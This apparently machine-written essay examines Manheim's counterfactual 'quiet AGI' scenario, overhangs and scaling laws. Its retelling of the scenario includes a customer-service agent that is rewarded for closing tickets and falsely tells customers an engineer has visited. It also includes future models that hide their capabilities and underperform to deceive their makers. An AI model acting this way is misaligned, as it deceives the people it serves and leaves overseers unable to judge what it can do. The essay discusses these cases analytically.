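# The Quiet AGI Timeline: Whether Scaling Laws Let AI Capability Build Up Unseen and Be Released Suddenly

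## The quiet timeline and the argument behind it

The quiet AGI timeline is an imagined history of artificial intelligence. David Manheim, who writes about AI safety and posts on the forum LessWrong as Davidmanheim, published it on 5 October 2025 in the essay "The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. In Manheim's history, nobody warns of AGI or sets out to build it. Companies start large-scale training years later than they really did, but they catch up quickly and attract little notice as they do.

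The plot depends on an argument about AI progress. Language models improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them. If that pattern holds whether or not anyone acts on it, a world that neglects large-scale training can still gain the capability later. Chips keep getting cheaper, so a company that notices the pattern late can gain in a year or two the capability that others would have built up over a decade. Two current disputes depend on whether this argument is right: whether the people who feared advanced AI brought it closer, and whether slowing AI down now would only lead to a sudden jump later.

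### Training, compute and loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Further training, called post-training, turns the text predictor into a useful assistant.

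The loss is the model's average error at prediction. The web essay *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* gives the usual definition, the negative log-likelihood per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Lower is better: a model scores zero on a token if it was certain of the right one, 0.69 if it gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave it one in ten. The loss measures only prediction, and how it relates to useful abilities is a separate question.

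Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, which Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, explains as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. A guide from the research organisation that Sevilla directs, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, contains a rule of thumb for counting them. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes twice as many again. That makes six, so:

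compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which by the rule corresponds to one pass over about 300 billion tokens.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, training data and compute. Developers use it to estimate a larger model's loss before training it. For example, *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post written before GPT-4's release, started with the scaling law that researchers had published in 2020 to judge how capable the model would be.

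### Whom Manheim is answering

Manheim wrote against a common charge, that the people who feared AI started the push to build it. Ben Landau-Taylor had made the charge at length about eight months earlier in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), published in Palladium Magazine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, and the effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds work on AI risk, told the world that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful. Landau-Taylor says software entrepreneurs took this as an invitation to build it. He points out that Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and that OpenAI's founding team drew explicitly on Yudkowsky's arguments. If he is right, advanced AI would be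 further off today without their warnings.

Manheim accepts much of this, including that DeepMind, OpenAI and the leading firms' early focus on safety sped up progress. But he thinks people who blame Yudkowsky assume that somebody would have cared about safety anyway, and that the alternative world would differ only in its slower progress. He therefore describes an alternative in which the concern about safety is missing too.

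He does not present the story as proof. He opens by saying he is wary of reasoning from fiction, and closes by conceding that "none of this is evidence". A coherent story can show that an outcome is possible and that an opponent has overlooked it, but not that the outcome was likely. The case for its likelihood therefore depends on the general claims about scaling that make the story coherent.

### The story by date

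In Manheim's world, Yudkowsky never speaks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or Sam Altman of OpenAI. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never start to worry. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

The technical milestones before 2020 still happen. They include AlexNet, the image-recognition network that in 2012 showed what graphics chips (GPUs) could do for AI, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which catches on because it splits easily across many chips. But companies buy GPUs and refit data centres years later than they really did, and nobody talks of making models larger and larger. Google Brain, Microsoft and a handful of Chinese laboratories do most of the research. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, for traffic routing and ad auctions instead of televised games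 of Go.

In 2021 cloud providers begin to sell language models as another infrastructure service, under labels such as "text-parrot beta". Manheim rates them at "GPT-2.5 level", between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. The blog Astral Codex Ten puts the training costs of those two models at $40,000 and $4 million, so a model halfway between them on a logarithmic scale would have cost about $400,000, very little for a cloud company. Hardly anyone pays to train models on human preferences, so the models are crude mimics. Customers learn to work around this and keep buying them because they save money. During the pandemic, procurement officers discover that such a model can negotiate unit prices better than the median human.

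By 2023 the models have spread widely without growing much. Large companies rent them from the cloud, while hobbyists and medium-sized firms use smaller ones that researchers inside the big companies have released under permissive licences. Hobbyists discover scaling by accident when they train much larger models on stolen datasets and see a significant improvement, but they cannot afford to continue. Over the next couple of years, the big companies quietly adopt the idea.

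The public learns about language models in a "productivity spring" in 2025, when the models already do much back-office work. Companies now deploy them as agents, programs that read mail, fill in forms and write to databases on their own. Their failures are undramatic. A telecom company's agent, rewarded for closing tickets quickly, tells customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. A hospital chain's agent writes discharge plans in jargon that nurses copy without fully understanding, and the fix is a mandatory template. Companies respond to such failures with dashboards. Meanwhile, serious scaling has begun, and the first trillion-parameter model goes unnoticed.

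Regulators spend 2026 reacting to individual incidents, and none of their rules slows the growth. New models as large as GPT-4 cost several million dollars each, while GPT-4 cost a hundred million or more. Manheim attributes the lower cost partly to cryptocurrency mining and ordinary commercial demand, which have kept chipmakers investing. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips, but in his scenario pandemic shortages and European antitrust pressure push it to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others. By 2026 all of them are expanding production. Microsoft, Google and their Chinese competitors pay for their data centres with their own cash and book the largest investments as internal spending, so few analysts see a change.

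At the start of 2027 these firms spend billions of dollars training models of "GPT-6 level" on 2027 hardware, and deploy them internally at once. The models become superhuman and increasingly misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend, and some of them hide what they can do. Outsiders think progress has stalled since 2026, because benchmark scores have hit their ceilings and product demonstrations look alike. By the time the alarm comes in 2028, automated systems run most of logistics, finance and infrastructure, and Manheim judges that it is probably too late. He says that the world of his scenario has now "mostly caught up" with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in April 2025. According to the summary that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial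 Revolution did.

### How large the imagined models are

Manheim gives one firm figure for training compute. He writes that the new models of 2025 use over "ten billion petaflops", which brings the world to "GPT-3.5 levels of compute". Engineers often use "petaflops" for a speed, a million billion operations per second, while Our World in Data uses the petaFLOP as a count of operations. Only the count makes sense here, because a machine running at ten billion petaflops would finish GPT-4's training in about two seconds. The figure is therefore 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁵, or 10²⁵ operations.

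That is too much for GPT-3.5. OpenAI has published no figure for either model, but Epoch AI estimates 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Manheim's models therefore have nearly four times the compute of GPT-3.5 and about half that of GPT-4, which makes them closer to GPT-4. The GPT-4 estimate is loose. It depends on secondhand reports about hardware and training time, and Epoch AI cites it as an example of its "speculative" class, where the 90% range extends by a factor of about 31 in either direction. If the reports are right, the range is much narrower, between 1.7 and 3.2 × 10²⁵. They describe about 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the peak.

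Manheim's number agrees with the rest of his description. A trillion parameters and a dataset of one or two trillion tokens come to roughly 10²⁵ operations by the rule of six, so the error is in the label. His next figure is harder to defend. He has datasets begin a rapid climb from trillions of tokens to quintillions "over the course of months". Training a trillion-parameter model on one quintillion tokens would take 6 × 10³⁰ operations, about 12,000 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's list up to mid-2025. The quintillions are best read as exaggeration for effect.

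With the label corrected, Manheim's 2025 frontier is two to three years late and about one-fiftieth the size of the real one. GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ operations in March 2023, and Epoch AI later counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. The first model past 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. Grok 4 followed in July at about 5 × 10²⁶. By that December, a single data center could have trained Manheim's model in about fifteen hours, based on the calculation in Lee (2025), *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month.

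With the correction, nearly all of the catching up now has to happen between 2026 and early 2027, when the firms reach "GPT-6 level", because going from 10²⁵ operations in 2025 to the size of GPT-4 in 2026 is only a doubling. Each whole number in OpenAI's series used to stand for about a hundred times more compute. By that convention, a GPT-6 would need 2 × 10²⁹ operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4, and the quiet firms would have to make that increase in about a year. The largest real training runs grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, over five years of very heavy investment.

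Manheim may have meant something milder, though he does not say so. Model names no longer reliably indicate training compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less of it than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If methods improved enough, a model could reach the level of a GPT-6 with far fewer operations. But then a world that had taken little interest in large models would need to have better methods as well as cheaper chips.

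### The argument in six steps

Manheim leaves his reasoning inside the narrative. Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Scaling laws fix what a given amount of compute would buy, whether or not anyone buys it.
2. The means of training go on improving while nobody scales up.
3. Whoever notices this can convert those means into capability quickly.
4. One firm, or a few, can do so alone.
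5. Outsiders do not see it coming.
6. So without the safety movement AGI comes somewhat later, more steeply and with less preparation.

His own prices illustrate how the steps work together. Suppose a model of GPT-4's size costs $100 million when companies first want one, and $5 million a few years later. A firm that waited those years and then spent the full $100 million could buy twenty times GPT-4's compute at once. Writers on AI call this kind of gap, between what could already be built and what has been built, an overhang. The longer nobody scales, the larger the overhang grows, provided the price keeps falling without the money that scaling companies would have spent.

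Manheim assumes the claim about scaling laws. In his world "the technology remained just as possible", and somebody "eventually notices scaling works". He offers no data for either statement, which is understandable in a short essay from 2025, since his readers had watched scaling work for five years. But the assumption is stronger than it looks, because the laws predict loss, and his story requires scaling to produce agents that can run a company's logistics.

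Manheim does give reasons for the continued improvement of the means, namely cryptocurrency, commercial demand for running models, and the break-up of ASML's monopoly. But these are causes inside a story, and the break-up never happened. It also has nothing to do with the absence of a safety movement, so it is a second change to the world. The change is convenient because it supplies the factories that a sudden rush for chips would need. Without it, the firms of 2026 might have the money and the idea and still wait years for hardware. The quick conversion in the third premise also depends on the break-up. Beyond that, Manheim only asserts the quick conversion, by having the models of 2027 follow soon after those of 2026.

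He gives more support for the claim that a few firms could manage it alone. He argues that Microsoft and Google are rich enough for "a few billion dollars here and there" to make little difference to their accounts, so they wouldn't have to make a public case to outside investors. In his story, several companies move at once and none pulls ahead. But a few billion dollars may be too low. Astral Codex Ten extended the trend in costs from one GPT to the next and estimated that a GPT-6 two full generations beyond GPT-4 would cost $75 billion. Hardware in 2027 would be cheaper than that trend assumes, but the cost would have to fall very far to make little difference to a firm's accounts.

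The story covers secrecy in the most detail. Companies keep the spending off their earnings calls, and military buyers prefer not to discuss their purchases. Firms use their best models internally, public benchmarks stop registering progress, and the models conceal some of their ability. An auditor or journalist could uncover the hidden spending, but a model that deliberately underperforms would deceive even its makers. Much of what goes unnoticed in the story is in plain view. Customers use the systems every day, but nobody recognizes how capable they have become.

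That failure to draw the conclusion comes from how Manheim set up his world. He removed everyone who took AGI seriously, including Hinton and Russell, who were already leading scientists in the field when they became worried. A world without such people will be less prepared, so the third part of his conclusion follows almost directly from the setup and would follow even if scaling laws did not exist. The scaling argument has to establish the date and the steepness.

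Manheim could be clearer about the arrival date. He says that the plausible alternative to the safety-minded firms "isn't a slower timeline", yet everything in his story up to 2026 happens years late. These claims are consistent only if the late starters recover nearly all of the lost time before the end, which is what he means by a slower ramp with a more explosive finish. The arrival date therefore depends on how steeply capability rises after the late start. If the firms of 2026 could turn money into capability only as fast as real companies did, a start two or three years late would mean an arrival two or three years late, and Landau-Taylor's charge would stand.

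The setup also assumes that without this particular circle of people, nobody else would have pushed for scale in the 2010s. The six steps leave out this historical claim. Manheim takes it as given, and it was the first thing readers disputed. The premise about improving means also depends on history. The Atlanta site that could train his 2025 model in fifteen hours exists because companies had already spent years competing to build larger models. Without that competition, the world would probably have had fewer chips, and how far a late starter could jump depends on how many fewer.

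## What an overhang is, and its kinds

Writers on AI used the word "overhang" a decade before GPT-3 to mean that powerful computers existed but nobody had written the right program for them. In Manheim's story, by contrast, researchers already have the transformer by 2020, but no company uses the available computers to train a much larger model because none thinks it is worth paying for.

### Computers waiting for a program

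Carl Shulman, then at Yudkowsky's institute, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford presented the idea at a conference in Munich in October 2010. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from a common forecast that cheap hardware would soon exceed the processing power of the human brain and that programmers would probably need less than two more decades to write the software.

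Sandberg (2010) argued in *Why early singularities are softer* that if hardware is the obstacle to human-level AI, someone will build it as soon as a large enough computer is affordable, and will have little computing power left for running copies. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving for years after they are good enough, so when someone finds the right program, there will be enough spare hardware to run it in many copies, much faster, or in a larger version. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that an early arrival would be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

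Manheim reaches nearly the same conclusion but attributes the delay to inattention, which a company can end with one budget decision. Sandberg attributed it to a scientific obstacle and doubted that money could remove it quickly. He thought 10,000 people researching for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people researching for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the one before.

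The idea spread quickly among people worried about AI. *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as saying that the overhang grows with every year the algorithm remains unsolved. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in 2012. The forecasting group AI Impacts still defines the term in this way. Its *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software, so that the first such system soon has many copies.

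Nick Bostrom widened the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of the book, gives his formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort applied to improving it divided by how strongly it resists improvement. Bostrom thought this resistance might be very low around human level because a project could buy much more hardware, the AI could read everything on the internet, or researchers could find a single missing insight when everything else was ready.

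A comment under the guide makes the good objection that nobody would have a human-level AI that can read very fast but has not yet read the internet, because its developers would surely have used all that text, and cheap hardware too, on the way to human level. Developers did do this with text. They trained language models on much of the web while the models were still far below human level, so nobody will get a sudden jump by showing the web to a human-level AI for the first time. Manheim has to explain why the companies in his story don't take advantage of useful hardware for years, and his answer is that nobody at these companies is thinking about AGI.

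These early definitions also concern the hardware for running a finished AI, whereas Manheim's argument depends on the hardware for training one. The two are related because training takes much more computation than use. By the rule of six, each token takes three times as much computation in training as in use. The chips that trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could therefore process about 900 billion tokens with the finished model in the same time, if they worked as efficiently. Any developer who has just finished a large training run has this surplus of hardware for running the model, whether the run came early or late.

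### Abilities waiting for users

In 2026 the word also has a commercial meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines a "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. George Osborne, who runs the company's work with governments, uses the term for a gap between users. He warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that a few countries may pull ahead while others fall behind in ways that are difficult to reverse. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* proposes wider access, along with the ability and incentive to use AI in real work. The company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames the way people use the tools. He says in Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) that employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or too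 big, such as billion-dollar problems.

OpenAI sells the product that would fill this gap, and others doubt its diagnosis. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product does not clearly meet a demand. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. If a model does a task in a demonstration but fails at it in an ordinary office, it lacks the ability for that office's purposes, so the definition of an overhang should not count the ability as unused there.

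A slowdown in AI progress can also have opposite effects on commercial overhangs and on overhangs of unused chips. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, says that commercial overhangs have formed because models are improving so rapidly, and that slower improvement would reduce them. A surplus of unused chips, however, can grow while training stands still. People who say that a slowdown creates or removes an overhang therefore need to specify which kind they mean.

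### Five kinds

| Kind | What is unused | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips that exist but that nobody uses for training | A company buys or reassigns the chips and trains a larger model |
| Algorithmic | Better methods that researchers know or could find but have not applied | Someone finds or adopts the method and trains a model with it |
| Data | Text, images or records on which nobody has trained a model | A developer collects and cleans the material and trains on it |
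| Elicitation | Abilities that a trained model has but does not show | A user finds the right prompt, or the developer does more post-training |
| Deployment | Abilities that a model shows but that few people use | People and firms get access and reorganise their work |

Releasing unused compute, methods or data usually takes a new training run and months of preparation. GPT-3 was one such release. A good prompt can draw out a hidden ability in an afternoon. Deployment needs no training, but it may still be the slowest kind of release, because a hospital or a bank has to change how its staff work.

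### Putting a number on it

For compute, methods and data, a single number can express the size of the gap. It uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency here means how many times less compute a developer needs for the same result than with the methods and data of some base year. Then:

overhang = log₁₀(effective compute of the largest feasible run) − log₁₀(effective compute of the largest actual run)

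An overhang of 1 means that someone could do a run ten times as large as any so far, and an overhang of 2 means a hundred times. Because the scale is logarithmic, the contributions of chips and methods add up. If a company could use ten times as many chips as anyone has used, with methods three times as efficient, the overhang is about 1 + 0.5, or 1.5. Better data raise efficiency, and a shortage of data limits how large a run is worth doing.

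Whether a training run is "feasible" depends on the actor, their budget and the date. In the earlier example, a model of GPT-4's size costs $100 million at first and $5 million a few years later. Suppose nobody has trained anything larger. At the later date, a firm with $100 million could pay for a run twenty times as large, which is an overhang of 1.3 orders of magnitude. With $2 billion, the overhang would be 2.6, assuming the order didn't raise the price of chips. At the earlier date, the firm with $100 million has no overhang, because it could only pay for a run of GPT-4's size. The hobbyists in Manheim's story never have an overhang, because they lack the money.

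The same calculation can be done with real figures from the end of 2025. Three months of computing at Microsoft's Atlanta site would come to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. With unchanged methods, Microsoft's overhang at that one site over three months was therefore about 0.5 orders of magnitude. A longer run or a second site would raise the figure, so an overhang estimate needs a time limit as well as a date.

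A LessWrong writer asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer considered this definition useless unless someone specifies the methods, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good ones. The writer preferred to define the term as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but mainly advised people to avoid it or define it every time.

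One commenter replied that this would leave no name for an important possibility, that researchers may be one or a few easy insights away from building AGI with far less compute than the largest runs so far. The commenter granted that the idea is fuzzy, since nobody knows how long an insight will take to find. Both sides have a point, and their views concern different parts of the formula. The writer's definition covers the compute part, which can be estimated from chips and prices, while the commenter's possibility belongs in the efficiency part, where any figure for undiscovered methods is a guess.

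### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess is one of the few fields where an algorithmic overhang can be measured after the fact. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a forum post from August 2020, reports 10,000 simulated matches in which the modern program Stockfish 8 played older programs and slower versions of itself, with the results converted to the speeds of old machines. Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. At its widest, the gap between modern and older programs was slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

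The experimenter repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time counting the positions that Stockfish examines, and estimated that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on a 1997 home computer, about ten years before the programs of the day did so. The post's measurements suggest an even earlier date. A 386 computer from 1989 examined about 1,000 positions a second, or 180,000 in three minutes, a normal time for a tournament move. Stockfish scored 2,977 with 136,500 positions per move. The gap may therefore be closer to seventeen years, although old machines had little memory and the conversion is rough.

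New hardware did not make up for old methods in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, where the older program Rebel 6 ran on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. The benefit of new methods also varies with the amount of compute. Halving Stockfish's compute lowered its rating by only 14 points at the top of the range but by 335 at the bottom, and the first post found that its advantage over older programs shrank on the slowest machines. A single figure for algorithmic efficiency is therefore an approximation that can fail far from the scale at which it was measured.

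The overhang in chess was algorithmic, and it concerned the compute needed to play, not to train. It was also visible only in hindsight. Nobody in 1994 had Stockfish's methods, and programmers needed the faster computers of later years to find them, even though the methods would have worked on slow ones. Stockfish's developers test each change in thousands of fast games, many lasting about 30 seconds. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 would need more than ten hours to do what the experimenter's machine, at 7.8 million positions a second, does in 30 seconds.

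### A network from 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, while the original misread 102.

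Karpathy then applied later methods without enlarging the network or adding images. He changed the formula for the error and the procedure for adjusting the parameters, shifted the images slightly to create new variants, and switched off random parts of the network during training. Mistakes fell from 82 to 32. Training took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days in 1989. That is a long wait for one experiment, but the hardware of the time could have produced the improvement.

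Enlarging the training set to 50,000 images also helped, cutting the error rate with the old methods from 4.1% to 2.7%. Combining the larger set with the new methods left only 24 mistakes. The case therefore shows both an algorithmic overhang and a data overhang, although in 1989 someone would have had to pay people to label the extra images.

Karpathy used little of the largest surplus, a roughly 3,000-fold gain in speed. He ran out of easy improvements and judged that much further progress would require a larger network. He also noted that many inventions of the intervening 33 years matter only in much larger networks. This is a problem for the quiet timeline, because researchers who never train large models have little reason to look for the methods those models need. Part of the algorithmic overhang may therefore be unavailable to them when they start training large models.

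### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers make one by training an existing pretrained model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it solves problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. For these early models, the extra training took on the order of 1% of the compute used to train the original model. Some of the gain came from better answers at the same length, but most came from the model's new ability to make use of far more text, about thirty times as much in one comparison.

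OpenAI's charts for o1 show both effects on a hard school mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the computation used to answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that much of the ability was already in the pretrained model, which makes this a case of elicitation. It is also an algorithmic overhang, because someone first had to find a training method that worked.

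The formula misses this jump unless the analyst counts reinforcement learning as a gain in efficiency, because a 1% increase in training compute adds only 0.004 to the logarithm. The new ability also makes each use more expensive, since a model that writes thirty times as much costs about thirty times as much to run.

The line between elicitation and ordinary training is also blurry. xAI had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by July 2025, according to a chart it showed at the launch of Grok 4. Reinforcement learning on that scale doubles the total training compute, so it does more than uncover what the model could already do.

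### Which kind the quiet timeline needs

The deployment overhang in Manheim's scenario is small because companies already use most of what their models can visibly do. By 2025, the models are running back offices. There is more room for elicitation, because hardly anyone pays for post-training, and discovering it would let a firm improve its existing models quickly and cheaply. But a model halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-3 has no hidden ability to run a country's logistics. The companies need much larger models or much better methods for that.

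The step from GPT-4's size in 2026 to a GPT-6 in early 2027 is an overhang of four orders of magnitude under the old naming convention. If better methods contributed as much to training as they did to chess over a decade, two to three orders of magnitude, the other one or two would still have to come from chips and money.

Manheim's scenario relies mostly on higher spending. If the companies in it go from spending $5 million on a model in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027, that thousandfold increase provides 3 of the 4 orders of magnitude, even if chips get no cheaper. Microsoft and Google could have spent billions years earlier, so this part of the overhang is an unused budget, though spending it within a year still depends on the supply of chips.

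## What scaling laws say about models nobody has trained

Manheim's first premise is that scaling laws determine how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute would be. This holds only if compute determines loss and loss determines ability. The evidence that compute determines loss is much stronger than the evidence that loss determines ability.

### The law of 2020 and its correction

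Joel Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese search company Baidu, reported in 2017 that neural networks often improve predictably as the network and its training data grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, showed in 2020 that this holds for language models over many orders of magnitude. As *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) summarises their result, the loss L is proportional to a power of the compute C:

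L(C) ∝ C^γ

The exponent γ is a small negative number, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, slightly below one.

Kaplan's group also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger and train them on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 came close to this recipe, with fewer than two tokens per parameter. Other companies then built larger and larger models while keeping the training text at about 300 billion tokens.

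*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers were wasting compute by training models that were too large on too little text. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, their 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

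They also fitted a formula for the loss itself:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term A / N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

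For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and data, is enough to train a model with 221 billion parameters on 4.4 trillion tokens. The two shrinking terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, which lowers the loss to about 1.86. The probability the model assigns to the correct token, taken as a geometric average, rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. That gain looks small for ten times the compute, but by this formula even a perfect model would reach only 18.5%.

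The original constants were unreliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the DeepMind paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early, and had then rounded the results. The original constants imply that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla on 20, which agrees with the new constants. The new constants are still imprecise, and the standard error of B is more than half its value.

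The table gives the loss under both sets of constants. The last three rows start from Chinchilla and split the compute evenly, so they do not describe how OpenAI built GPT-4.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
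| GPT-4's compute (2 × 10²⁵) | 410 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 times GPT-4's compute | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 1.73 | 1.83 |

The last row is the "GPT-6 level" of Manheim's 2027, if the name still means what it used to mean.

### Why the law covers runs that never happened

A scaling law predicts the loss of a model that nobody has trained, much as an engineer who has hung several weights on a spring can work out how far it would stretch under a weight that nobody has hung on it. The prediction is that if someone trains a model with N parameters on D tokens, the loss will come out near L. This can be true even if nobody ever trains the model, which is the part of Manheim's argument that makes untrained capability look like a stored resource.

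Such predictions have proved accurate in tests. The Marin project, which publishes its models and methods, registered a forecast of the loss of its largest Delphi model before training it. The model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and was within 0.2% of the actual loss. In the Chinchilla example, an error of that size corresponds to misjudging the compute by about a tenth.

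But the forecast holds only for the training method used in the smaller runs. Kaplan's group and Hoffmann's team at DeepMind both trained transformers on text but found different laws. Hoffmann's team attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for all its runs, which made short training look less effective than it is. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that the schedule had little effect on the law. It traced part of the disagreement to the warm-up, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises, which was too long for the smaller models.

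Small technical choices of this kind changed how low a loss a given amount of compute could reach. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that switching from the 2020 recipe to the 2022 one let a developer reach the same loss with 1.75 times less compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times less for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Compute determines the loss only for a given method, and methods keep improving. A firm that relied on the best scaling law available in 2021 would therefore have seriously underestimated what its chips could do.

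The forecast also assumes enough data of the same kind. DeepMind's formula, fitted to its own collection of web text, gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that another of DeepMind's methods gives 73 billion when applied to a public collection called C4. Some of the difference comes from the fitting method. The rule that parameters and tokens should grow together held up well on both C4 and computer code, so the general shape of the law seems to carry over to new data better than its constants do.

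Getting enough text is a harder problem. The formula assumes that the model reads each token only once, and the last row of the table requires 820 trillion tokens. Compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text, according to *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues. The usual remedies, repeating the text and enlarging the model, eventually cause overfitting, in which the model fits its training text more closely but gets worse at predicting new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues prevented this by using weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, at 30 times its usual strength. The loss then fell steadily as they enlarged the model, but towards a limit. Manheim's firms would have roughly the same web text as everyone else, so chips alone would not get them to the loss in the last row.

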